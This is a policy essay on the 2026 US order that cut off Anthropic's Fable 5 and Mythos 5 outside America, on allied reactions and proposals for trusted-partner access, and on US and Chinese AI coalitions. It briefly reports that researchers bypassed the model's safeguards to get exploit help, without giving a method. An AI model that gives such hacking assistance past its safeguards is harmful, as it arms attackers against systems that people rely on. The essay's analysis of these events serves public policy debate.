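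A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today. The bill is weak evidence of that, since legislators sometimes propose a law only to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

The government's best reply is that a rival could acquire some of the technology through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering software. With much work, a skilled programmer can reconstruct something like a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. By the same logic, the mere possibility that someone will distil a model should not turn an ordinary prompt into a release. This seems right as a reading of the present rules, though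 Congress or the department could reasonably decide that distillation has become common enough to need a new rule.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, in which a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This might support a ban on certain hacking outputs. But Lutnick's letter covered two whole models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help make. It also applied a rule about a few hostile countries to the entire world, which Mayer Brown calls "without precedent".

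Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export act and had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the federal court in Washington to strike the order down. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling or dismissal had been reported by early December. The withdrawal may have ended the dispute, since federal courts generally do not rule on orders that are no longer in force. They can make an exception when the government might repeat the action. Until a court or Congress settles whether the act allows such an order, the department can still try the same argument on another company.

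### Eighteen days without the models

European politicians reacted angrily. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The European Commission was more restrained and warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", The Decoder reported. The G7 leaders met at Evian during the shutdown, and Amodei was a guest at one working lunch.

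Japan's response was quieter and more practical. By 16 June the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, had posted that Tokyo's understanding with the US Treasury was unchanged, according to a reporter quoted in *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), a transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency. She spoke with Bessent online on 22 June. Two days later, after meeting executives of Google's parent company, she announced that Japan's three largest banks could use an advanced Google model, according to Jiji Press' *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google's Advanced AI Tool* (2026). The matter was urgent for the banks, whose association had just warned that they might have to suspend services such as cash machines to protect customers from AI-assisted attacks. The Google model gave them an alternative to Anthropic's, but Google is also American, so another order from Washington could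 cut off that access too.

The disruption was probably small, though no government or company seems to have published a measurement of it. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short a time for a hospital to rebuild its systems around it, which also makes Legion's claim of existential harm surprising. Anthropic's other models kept working. The order did not name Mythos Preview, so some partners may have kept that older model. Shamir points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers comparable to Fable, was still available, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their administration. He makes an exception for some cyberdefence work, where a weaker model might miss a flaw that an attacker later finds.

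### Emergency, bad process or retaliation

Supporters of the order regard it as a sensible precaution. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out their argument that officials who learn on a Friday that hostile states might unlock a hacking tool should stop access first and examine the evidence afterwards. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

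Anthropic's tests are the main evidence against this view. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, most of them weaker models of its own, and all eight could do it, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, the order kept nothing from China that it did not already have. The tests are Anthropic's own, and the government has not published its evidence, so the danger may have been greater than the company admits. But the precautionary argument justifies a weekend's cutoff much better than one of eighteen days. It also does not explain why the order's terms left every American free to use a model that officials considered dangerous.

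Rasser blames the process, because the government had no standard way to check Amazon's claim and no milder remedy to use while checking it. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger, so the company had to guess what to fix. A shorter suspension, or one limited to the affected hacking functions, might have been enough. The treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later supports Rasser's view, since officials again had to improvise, this time with a request that the White House then said was not a restriction.

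The suspicion of retaliation comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. When Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, she found that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Just Security noted in June that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic when other companies' models might have similar weaknesses.

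However, the judge ruled on the Pentagon's measures, not on the Commerce Department's order. Officials also restricted OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the Pentagon, within two weeks. They restored access to Anthropic's models fairly quickly, and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Officials may have treated OpenAI more mildly only because of timing, since a request is enough to delay a model that nobody is using yet.

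Bad process is the best supported of these explanations, but the others may also be true. Some officials may have been sincerely alarmed while others were glad to see Anthropic suffer. Without published evidence or criteria, neither side can show whether the government treated Anthropic fairly.

### Rasser's proposed agency

The review agency Rasser wants Congress to create would have its own funding and new emergency legal powers, so officials would no longer have to stretch export law to cover a chatbot. It would apply the same process to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Meta and any other developer whose model raised comparable concerns. It would also work toward mutual recognition with allies.

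If such an agency had received Amazon's report in June, it would have tried to reproduce the result, compared Fable 5 with models already on the market, and shown Anthropic the evidence. If the danger looked real, it could have suspended the affected functions for a few days. Britain's institute, which had tested Fable's safeguards before launch, could have checked the finding at the same time. The actual order did not exempt British users despite the institute's earlier testing.

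A likely objection is that companies would capture the agency and make it serve the industry it was supposed to control, or that whoever held power would use it for political ends. Rasser replies that something like capture had already happened, because one company's unchecked claim was enough to remove another company's product. This shows that the present system is bad, but a permanent agency could still be captured in ways that an improvised decision cannot.

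Anthropic has offered the government staff and computing power for its tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington while CAISI examined GPT-5.6. An agency that depends on such help will find it awkward to fail those companies' models. Anthropic is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft criteria are how much new ability the bypass gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, and an agency would need something like them, but it should not let the companies it judges decide how serious a bypass must be to trigger a suspension.

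Rasser's plan includes real resources for the agency and safeguards against capture, and both matter more than the agency's name. Congress could give the agency its own computers, require it to publish its reasons, and make each emergency order expire unless a second team reproduced the finding. Political misuse is harder to prevent, because an administration that wants to punish a company can appoint people who will help. Allied participation might offer some protection, because an American official would find it harder to present a grudge as a security problem if the British and Japanese governments had seen the evidence and disagreed.

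### What the allies learned about their dependence

The June order showed that the US government can cut off a model in every allied country within hours, without a new law, a court hearing or notice to the governments concerned. Neither allied status nor Anthropic's vetting of its partners prevented the cutoff. Data centres in Europe would not have preserved access, because the order bound Anthropic wherever its servers were.

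The episode is much weaker evidence about American intentions. The US government asked its allies for nothing in return for access, so nobody knows whether it would use a cut-off to win a dispute over trade or defence. The shutdown was also too short to show how much harm a serious loss of access would do, since most users could wait or switch to another American model. A year-long ban covering all the leading American developers would be a far more serious test, especially for a country that by then ran its tax office or hospitals on their models.

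## Proposals to give trusted allies access under shared rules

Since June 2026, American and allied officials have discussed an exchange that could prevent another cutoff. The United States would guarantee its allies access to its best models. In return, the allies would accept security conditions, such as vetting users and keeping logs, and safety rules, such as tests before release. This would be a form of tiered access, in which countries or users get different models, or the same models on different conditions. A "trusted partner" would be a country or institution that gets restricted models because it meets the agreed conditions.

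The guarantee is limited because the US government does not own the models. It can promise not to block a sale to a British hospital, but a company could still decline to sell unless it also signs or Congress compels it. Anthropic itself chose to restrict Mythos in April.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

The United States had already tried tiered access for chips. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided other countries into three groups.

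| Group | Members | Advanced chips they could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Canada | No limit |
| Most other countries | About 120, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India | About 50,000 per country through 2027, with ways to get more |
| Countries under US arms embargoes | About two dozen, including China, Russia and Iran | None |

A country with a cap on chips could roughly double it by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security, and a data-centre company could qualify for more chips by meeting strict security standards. The rule also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, though companies could send them freely among the close allies. It did not restrict using models over the internet, so a bank in Warsaw could have kept using Claude.

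The rule counted ten EU members as close allies and capped chip exports to the other seventeen, including Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The caps also divided the EU's single market, since a company could build a huge data centre in Germany but might face a limit in Poland. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, warned that the rule would push buyers toward Chinese suppliers.

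On 13 May 2025, four months after the rule was issued and two days before companies had to comply, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. The department complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The United States had written the list of favoured allies alone, so even those allies had no promise that they would stay on it.

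The new administration preferred to sell AI technology to allies rather than ration it. Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach* (2025) describes its American AI Exports Program, which was to offer allies packages of American chips, models and software so that they would not adopt an adversary's technology. The programme had no caps, but it did not protect buyers from an order like the one in June 2026.

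### What the G7 discussed at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, while Anthropic's two models were offline. At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. One diplomat said that the "trusted partners" could be countries or companies. If Canada were the partner, for example, Canadian officials could decide which hospitals qualified, but if each hospital had to be a partner, Washington would vet them one by one.

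None of this appeared in the leaders' texts. They adopted nine statements, none about AI alone, which Macron listed at the close in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026). Frontier models appear in a single paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). That paragraph asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information, but it does not mention access. The statement also calls on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", five days after Washington imposed a sweeping one, but that passage is mainly about energy.

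Macron said the leaders had also agreed to build a platform for democracies to set common standards. He wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes, but said the answer "cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". The digital ministers' follow-up meeting in October produced only a non-binding chair's statement.

The company heads were more specific than the governments. Over lunch on the last day, Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models, trade in chips and components that excluded China, and the risks of AI-assisted hacking and bioterrorism, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Altman proposed an international forum to set testing standards. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters afterwards that such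 standards could be a "pathway" to continued access, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The lunch produced no binding commitment, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

Canada gave the warmest response. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could take the lead on standards and compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The board coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries. Its standards are not legally binding, and members put them into their own laws. This arrangement would suit governments wary of a foreign regulator, but the board cannot stop one member from cutting off another, which is what the allies complained about in June.

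Carney was also hedging. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reports that he said on his way to the summit that the shutdown showed a need to "build out and diversify", and in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, sees the same pairing of policies across the group, and points out that AI companies from every G7 country were at the lunch. The two policies are compatible, because a country that can manage without American models for a while is in a better position to negotiate for them.

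### What has become of the scheme

American officials were already using the phrase "trusted partners" for organisations that the US government selects to receive a new model before the public does. The executive order of 2 June uses it this way, as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The trusted partners that Lutnick exempted from the June order were also American, so the allies at Evian were in effect asking to join an American domestic list.

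Proposals to give trusted allies access under shared rules made little visible progress over the summer. The Commerce Department lifted the June controls but kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The European Commission was still trying to get Mythos and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, asked for partners to help design the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

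In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. An anonymous source quoted in TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* said it would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. By early August the administration had a framework for reviewing models, but Axios could not determine whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. Even American companies were confused in September, when The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership in the whitelist as highly sought after and poorly understood.

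The clearest improvement for an ally came in October, when the US administration stopped asking developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal helped Britain, but the episode also showed how insecure the institute's access was, because a request from Washington had been enough to interrupt work with one of its closest intelligence partners.

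As of early December, the US government does not seem to have published a list of allied partners or the conditions for joining. Some foreign institutions have access to Mythos through Anthropic's own programme, but none has a public guarantee of keeping it.

### Three plans from the companies

By mid-July, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each published a plan for regulating frontier models. All three want outsiders to test the models before release and the United States to lead, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes. They differ over how much power Washington should have. Altman borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and Amodei from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Hassabis borrows from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under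 federal supervision.

| | Altman, OpenAI | Amodei, Anthropic | Hassabis, Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A US-led forum of governments and experts | A US federal agency | A US standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the government |
| Power over models | Certifies countries and companies, and gives access to those that comply | Can block or withdraw a model from the start | Voluntary review at first; later, models must pass to enter the US market |
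| What allies would get | The technology, if they follow the rules | Structured access, in his proposal at Evian | A starting point for international standards |

Amodei's plan is the strictest. It would require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks called the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for long queues. It also reports his more serious objection, that China would not adopt the same constraints.

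Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a more gradual plan. Developers would share a model up to 30 days before release, and the testing body would update its tests about every three months. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before they could be sold in the United States. The body could even coordinate a slowdown. This plan probably came closest to being adopted. Within days, the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

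The Hassabis plan would give allies an official American test result to recognise, which they now lack. But a French or Canadian developer would have to pass that test to reach its largest export market, and Hassabis does not mention foreign governments among the board's members.

Altman's forum is the only one of the three bodies whose stated purpose includes sharing the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as wanting to make it available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". The article also notes that the nuclear comparison is imperfect because inspectors can examine an enrichment plant far more easily than they can tell what a company is training in its data centres.

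Each company would gain from its own plan. OpenAI wants foreign customers, and its forum would reward good behaviour with access to its products. When it limited access to GPT-5.6 in June, it said such government control should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Anthropic already tests heavily, so compulsory testing would burden it less than rivals that test less. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in late July Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips and distillation, which would slow the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's. Google can easily afford an industry levy, and it would help write the first tests, since Hassabis wants the body he proposes to consult frontier developers on them.

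Critics have therefore accused the companies of writing rules that only large firms can follow. The analyst Carmi Levy, quoted in Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), called the Hassabis plan a "self-serving roadmap". The plan would exempt small developers until their models reached the frontier, which partly answers the criticism, but the exemption does not help a company like Mistral or Cohere, which hopes to reach the frontier with a fraction of Google's money. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments accept the companies' offer, add public officials and civil society to the process, and make the results enforceable. This is sensible, but it leaves open how anyone would enforce an agreement against the United States.

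### Whether partners can protect the models and want them enough

The exchange works only if partners can keep the models secure and value access enough to accept the rules, and if the leader can bind itself not to withdraw access later.

Security depends mostly on how a partner receives the model. A hospital that uses Mythos over the internet never holds the weights, so nobody can steal them from it. Someone could still steal a password or use the hospital's account to collect answers for distillation. Vetting, access logs and limits on unusual use reduce these risks, and allied institutions can do this about as well as American ones. Restricting access to Americans does not guarantee security either. China has reportedly gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions, according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*. A partner that holds the weights needs much stronger security,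 and perhaps only a handful of allied governments could protect the weights from a determined intelligence service.

Whether partners value access enough to accept shared rules depends on what Washington asks for. The best models are modestly more useful than open or cheap alternatives for drafting letters, and the gap is larger for finding software flaws. Banks and cybersecurity agencies would accept a lot of paperwork for a model that finds flaws before attackers do. But on 1 July, while the EU was still asking for access to Mythos, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the bloc's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". European governments would probably agree to log every request and report misuse quickly. They would be much less likely to weaken the AI Act, and a demand to buy no Chinese technology would divide them.

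### Why a promise of access is hard to believe

The U.S. promise of access is the hardest part of the exchange because it faces what economists call a commitment problem. When the two sides sign, the United States gains from promising access because it gets customers and better security abroad. Once the allies have adopted the models and the rules, it already has much of what it wanted, and if officials then receive an alarming report, cutting off foreigners may look like the safest choice. The allies can foresee this, so they will discount the promise from the start.

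The June order illustrated the problem, because it made no exception for allied institutions that Anthropic had vetted and that had broken no rules. Its quick reversal is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that shutdowns also hurt the United States. But CEPA worries that the trusted partners scheme would make access a privilege Washington could grant or remove at will, and current law already allows this.

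The risk of losing access can determine whether a partner should adopt an American model. Suppose a tax office can spend €50 million to rebuild its systems around one, which then saves it €20 million a year. A sudden and permanent cutoff would cost another €60 million in disruption. If the chance of a cutoff is 10% a year, access lasts ten years on average, and the office comes out €90 million ahead, ignoring interest. At 25% a year, access lasts four years on average, so the office saves €80 million but spends €110 million, and it should not start.

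A guaranteed year of notice would give the office time to switch. If that reduced the disruption to €20 million, the office would gain €30 million even at 25%, with average access lengthened to five years. The project would again be worth doing, even though the promise of access would be no more permanent. Allies may therefore do better to negotiate over how access ends than to demand that it never end. No American president will give up the power to stop a dangerous model in an emergency, and an ally that asks for this will probably get vague wording instead.

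### Statute, treaty, notice and hosting

A statute would be the most useful remedy. Congress could bar the Commerce Department from restricting listed allies' use of a model unless officials made a specific written finding, and could make each restriction expire after a few days unless officials renewed it with evidence. Defence trade offers a good precedent. In 2023, Congress told the State Department to exempt Australia and Britain from most licences for American defence goods if their own export controls were comparable. Australia tightened its law, and the exemption took effect in September 2024. It likewise gave allies easier access in return for better security, although it excluded the most sensitive technologies.

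A later Congress can repeal a statute, but repeal is slow and public. The larger risk is that a president would use another law, such as the one that allows sanctions in a declared emergency, so the statute would have to rule that out too. Congress has also not yet passed any law on frontier models.

A treaty may be no stronger than a simpler agreement. It needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have ended treaties alone. Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him. In 2019 the United States left a nuclear missile treaty with Russia after giving the six months' notice that the text required. A treaty would therefore give an ally notice of withdrawal more than permanence. A simpler agreement can also require notice, so a treaty's main advantage is that breaking it is more embarrassing.

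A notice period places little burden on Washington and, as the tax office example shows, is valuable to the ally. It can cover withdrawals for policy reasons, such as a trade dispute or a decision to reserve a model for Americans, but not real emergencies. The agreement would have to specify who decides whether there is an emergency, because officials could otherwise avoid giving notice by calling any withdrawal an emergency.

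Hosting on allied soil helps only if the ally controls the machines, because an order like the one in June also applies to an American company's servers abroad. If the British government held the weights itself, as the Pentagon effectively does with its version of Claude, Washington could not switch the model off remotely. But the British copy would be one more target for Chinese and Russian spies. It would still be useful after a cutoff, though within a year the free alternatives might be better. Hosting therefore makes the American promise more credible but the models harder to protect, and it probably makes sense only for a few defence and cybersecurity users.

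### What an agreement with Britain would have to specify

Britain is a good case because it has a capable testing institute, long experience of handling American secrets, and banks that were still waiting for access to Mythos in the summer. An agreement would have to settle at least these points.

1. Which models it covers. A list of names would be out of date within months, so the text should cover any model that passes an agreed capability test, including successors.
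2. Who may use them. The obvious candidates are government departments, the AI Security Institute, hospitals, banks and power companies. The text must also cover their foreign employees, since the June order applied to individuals by nationality.
3. What version they get, and when. British users could receive a new model at the same time as American trusted partners, or a month later with stronger safeguards.
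4. How they must protect it. The terms could include vetted staff, access logs, a ban on resale and distillation, and a report to both governments within 72 hours of any breach.
5. Which tests count. Each government's institute would accept the other's reports, with a right to see the evidence and to retest.
6. When Washington may suspend access. A flaw that testers have reproduced would be a valid reason. A quarrel over digital taxes or defence spending would not.
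7. How a suspension works. In an emergency it could begin at once, but it should cover only the affected functions and end after seven days unless both institutes confirm the danger. Any other withdrawal would need twelve months' notice.
8. What happens if either side breaks the terms. Britain might keep the last approved version on its own servers during a dispute, and the United States might suspend a careless bank without punishing the whole country.
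9. What the developers promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to sign separate contracts on price and capacity, or a company short of chips could serve its American customers first.

Washington would resist giving a British institute a say over an emergency suspension. A compromise would let Washington extend a suspension alone, but only after publishing its reasons and hearing from the British testers. Britain would need a new law to make foreign developers cooperate with its institute. The two governments could sign most of these terms as an executive agreement within months, but the limits on suspension would bind a later president only if Congress wrote them into export law.

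## What a bloc-based AI order is and whether one is forming

The United States would create an AI bloc if it signed agreements like this with a dozen allies and each ally also promised to avoid Chinese models. In a bloc-based AI order, groups of states share AI technology and rules among their members and limit what they share with rival groups. People often use "bloc" for much looser groupings, so four tests can help distinguish the two.

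1. Exclusive membership: a state cannot belong to the group and to a rival one.
2. Shared rules inside: members apply the same requirements, for example on securing technology or testing models.
3. Restrictions on outsiders: members withhold chips or models from states outside the group.
4. Pressure on members: a member that deals with a rival loses something, such as money or access.

Few groups would pass all four completely, so the answer is a matter of degree. CoCom, a Cold War body, came close. The United States and its allies used it from 1949 to 1994 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and its partners. Members agreed on lists of controlled goods, and each needed the others' consent to sell the most sensitive ones. When a Toshiba subsidiary secretly sold the Soviets machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, Congress banned the subsidiary's products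 from the American market for three years. CoCom never had a treaty, so a group can have real force even if its founding text is non-binding.

An alliance commits its members to defend one another, but they can usually buy technology from anyone. Germany has hosted American troops for decades and still let the Chinese company Huawei supply much of its mobile network. A standards club has shared rules but is open to anyone who follows them. A market with one dominant supplier can leave buyers as dependent as a bloc would, but nobody punishes a buyer for going elsewhere. TSMC does not ask its chip customers to avoid other manufacturers.

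### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to chips and models. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine founders: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD were guests. India joined in February 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the group at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by the summer. At a summit in June, 35 economies signed a looser statement on "AI opportunity".

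The EU joined Pax Silica, an American partnership on AI supply chains, on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The June order was then still blocking Europeans from two Anthropic models.

On 15 November, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat for Pax Silica's founders. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the text. The governments agreed on a common framework for identifying two kinds of assets that they want to protect together:

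- sensitive technologies, including goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capacity, whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military advantage or economic leverage
- critical infrastructure, including ports, energy networks, communications systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them

The signatories also proposed five working groups on "pro-innovation" policy, the adoption of superintelligence (the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI) across the economy, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. They promised stronger enforcement of their national policies against "undue access, influence or control". However, the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

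Israel's representative, Erez Askal, who heads the country's National AI Directorate, described the result as a gain in independence, saying that true technological sovereignty comes through "Collaborative Sovereignty and deep alliances" (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, 2026). This is reasonable for a small country that could never make its own advanced chips. But the declaration gives Israel no right to chips or models, so its independence still depends on American goodwill.

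### How far the American side meets the tests

Pax Silica's members share few rules. Their common framework for identifying sensitive technologies could become a list like CoCom's, with every member controlling the same goods, but it is not one yet. The framework deals with protecting technology from theft and disruption, and nothing in the published account would require a developer to test a frontier model or report an incident. Even if Pax Silica became a tight bloc, it would not by itself give the allies common rules for frontier AI.

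Restrictions on outsiders exist, but they come from national laws. The American controls on chips and the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines all predate Pax Silica. With models, Washington has so far acted more on its own than as the leader of a bloc, since the June order cut off Japan and Britain, both founding members of Pax Silica, along with everyone else.

The best evidence of a bloc is a draft State Department letter that Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) revealed in August. The draft warns the 35 signatories of the June statement that they will lose their place in the American coalition if they also sign up to a rival framework: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It never mentions China, but *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) identifies the rival as China's new World AI Cooperation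 Organization (WAICO).

Kazakhstan was the reason for the letter. It joined Pax Silica in June and later the Chinese framework (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pax Silica*), and was the only country known to have joined both. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, so Washington would lose something by expelling it. The draft letter shows that some officials want to make members choose, but it is unclear whether the State Department ever sent it. If it did, and if Kazakhstan then had to choose, the American side would meet the tests of exclusive membership and pressure on members.

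The State Department had described Pax Silica more gently at the start, saying in a statement that LatestLY published that it was "not about isolating others". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) nonetheless describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China on supply chains. Both descriptions could have been accurate in December 2025, but by August they were hard to reconcile with a letter telling partners to choose.

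Pressure also works better when members have something to lose, and Washington has not yet given them much. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) searched public records and could not establish that the department had spent any of it. A second project, worth up to $50 million, would use AI to check cargo, starting in Panama, but the same search found no confirmed recipient. Divided among two dozen members, the full $250 million would be about $10 million each. Microsoft has pledged many times the fund's total for AI infrastructure in India.

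Membership can also reduce a government's support at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines, a Pax Silica member, protested against a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The Philippine government did not sign the AI pact in San Francisco, though there is no evidence that the protests were the reason.

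### The American AI exports programme

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, including chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department selects which packages to promote, and these get diplomatic support and easier access to government loans and guarantees. The companies still need any export licences the law requires.

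The programme is meant to win customers before China does. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said the United States must ensure that "American-led systems are the global default". This describes a market with a dominant supplier, plus government finance. As announced, the programme did not require a buyer to give up Chinese technology, so a ministry could take an American package and run a Chinese model on another server.

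Buying AI from a single supplier could help form a bloc later. Once a country has built its hospitals and tax system around one supplier's chips, software and models, it may find switching too expensive, and the supplier's government can then add conditions. For example, a loan agreement could forbid Chinese equipment in the same data centre. Buyers should therefore check the terms for renewal and withdrawal, where such a condition would probably appear.

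### China's AI diplomacy

China proposed WAICO in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include the United States and Japan. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) reports that WAICO had "come into being" in Shanghai. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, addressed a conference there.

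Xi offered developing countries practical benefits. Over five years, China would provide 5,000 places in AI training programmes, let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system, and work with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to set up centres for using AI. None of this would cost China much, but officials in poor countries may find training places or flood warnings more useful than a working group on supply-chain security.

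China has put forward a series of plans at the UN since 2023 and presents itself as a provider of public goods. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, accept that this effort may be more performance than substance, but argue that it still gains China influence while Washington stands aside. They worry most that Chinese standards could spread as cheap Chinese open-weight models do. Chinese rules treat a model's safety partly as a matter of political control, and a benchmark from a government think tank includes a category for "sensitive politics", which covers topics such as territorial sovereignty.

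That could happen, but foreign users are less tied to Chinese standards than to Chinese models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to discuss Taiwan, and a government can use the model without adopting the benchmark. Publishing weights is also nearly the opposite of restricting outsiders, because American companies can download them too.

In 2025, China responded to American tariffs by putting export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. The controls reduced supplies to the United States and other countries, according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). So China can cut other countries off from essential materials, but it has not reserved those materials for members of WAICO.

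China objects to the American project in principle. The day after the San Francisco signing, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026)). When asked about the draft letter in August, another spokesperson, Lin Jian, said that each country had the right to choose its partners (ChinaTechNews, *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026)).

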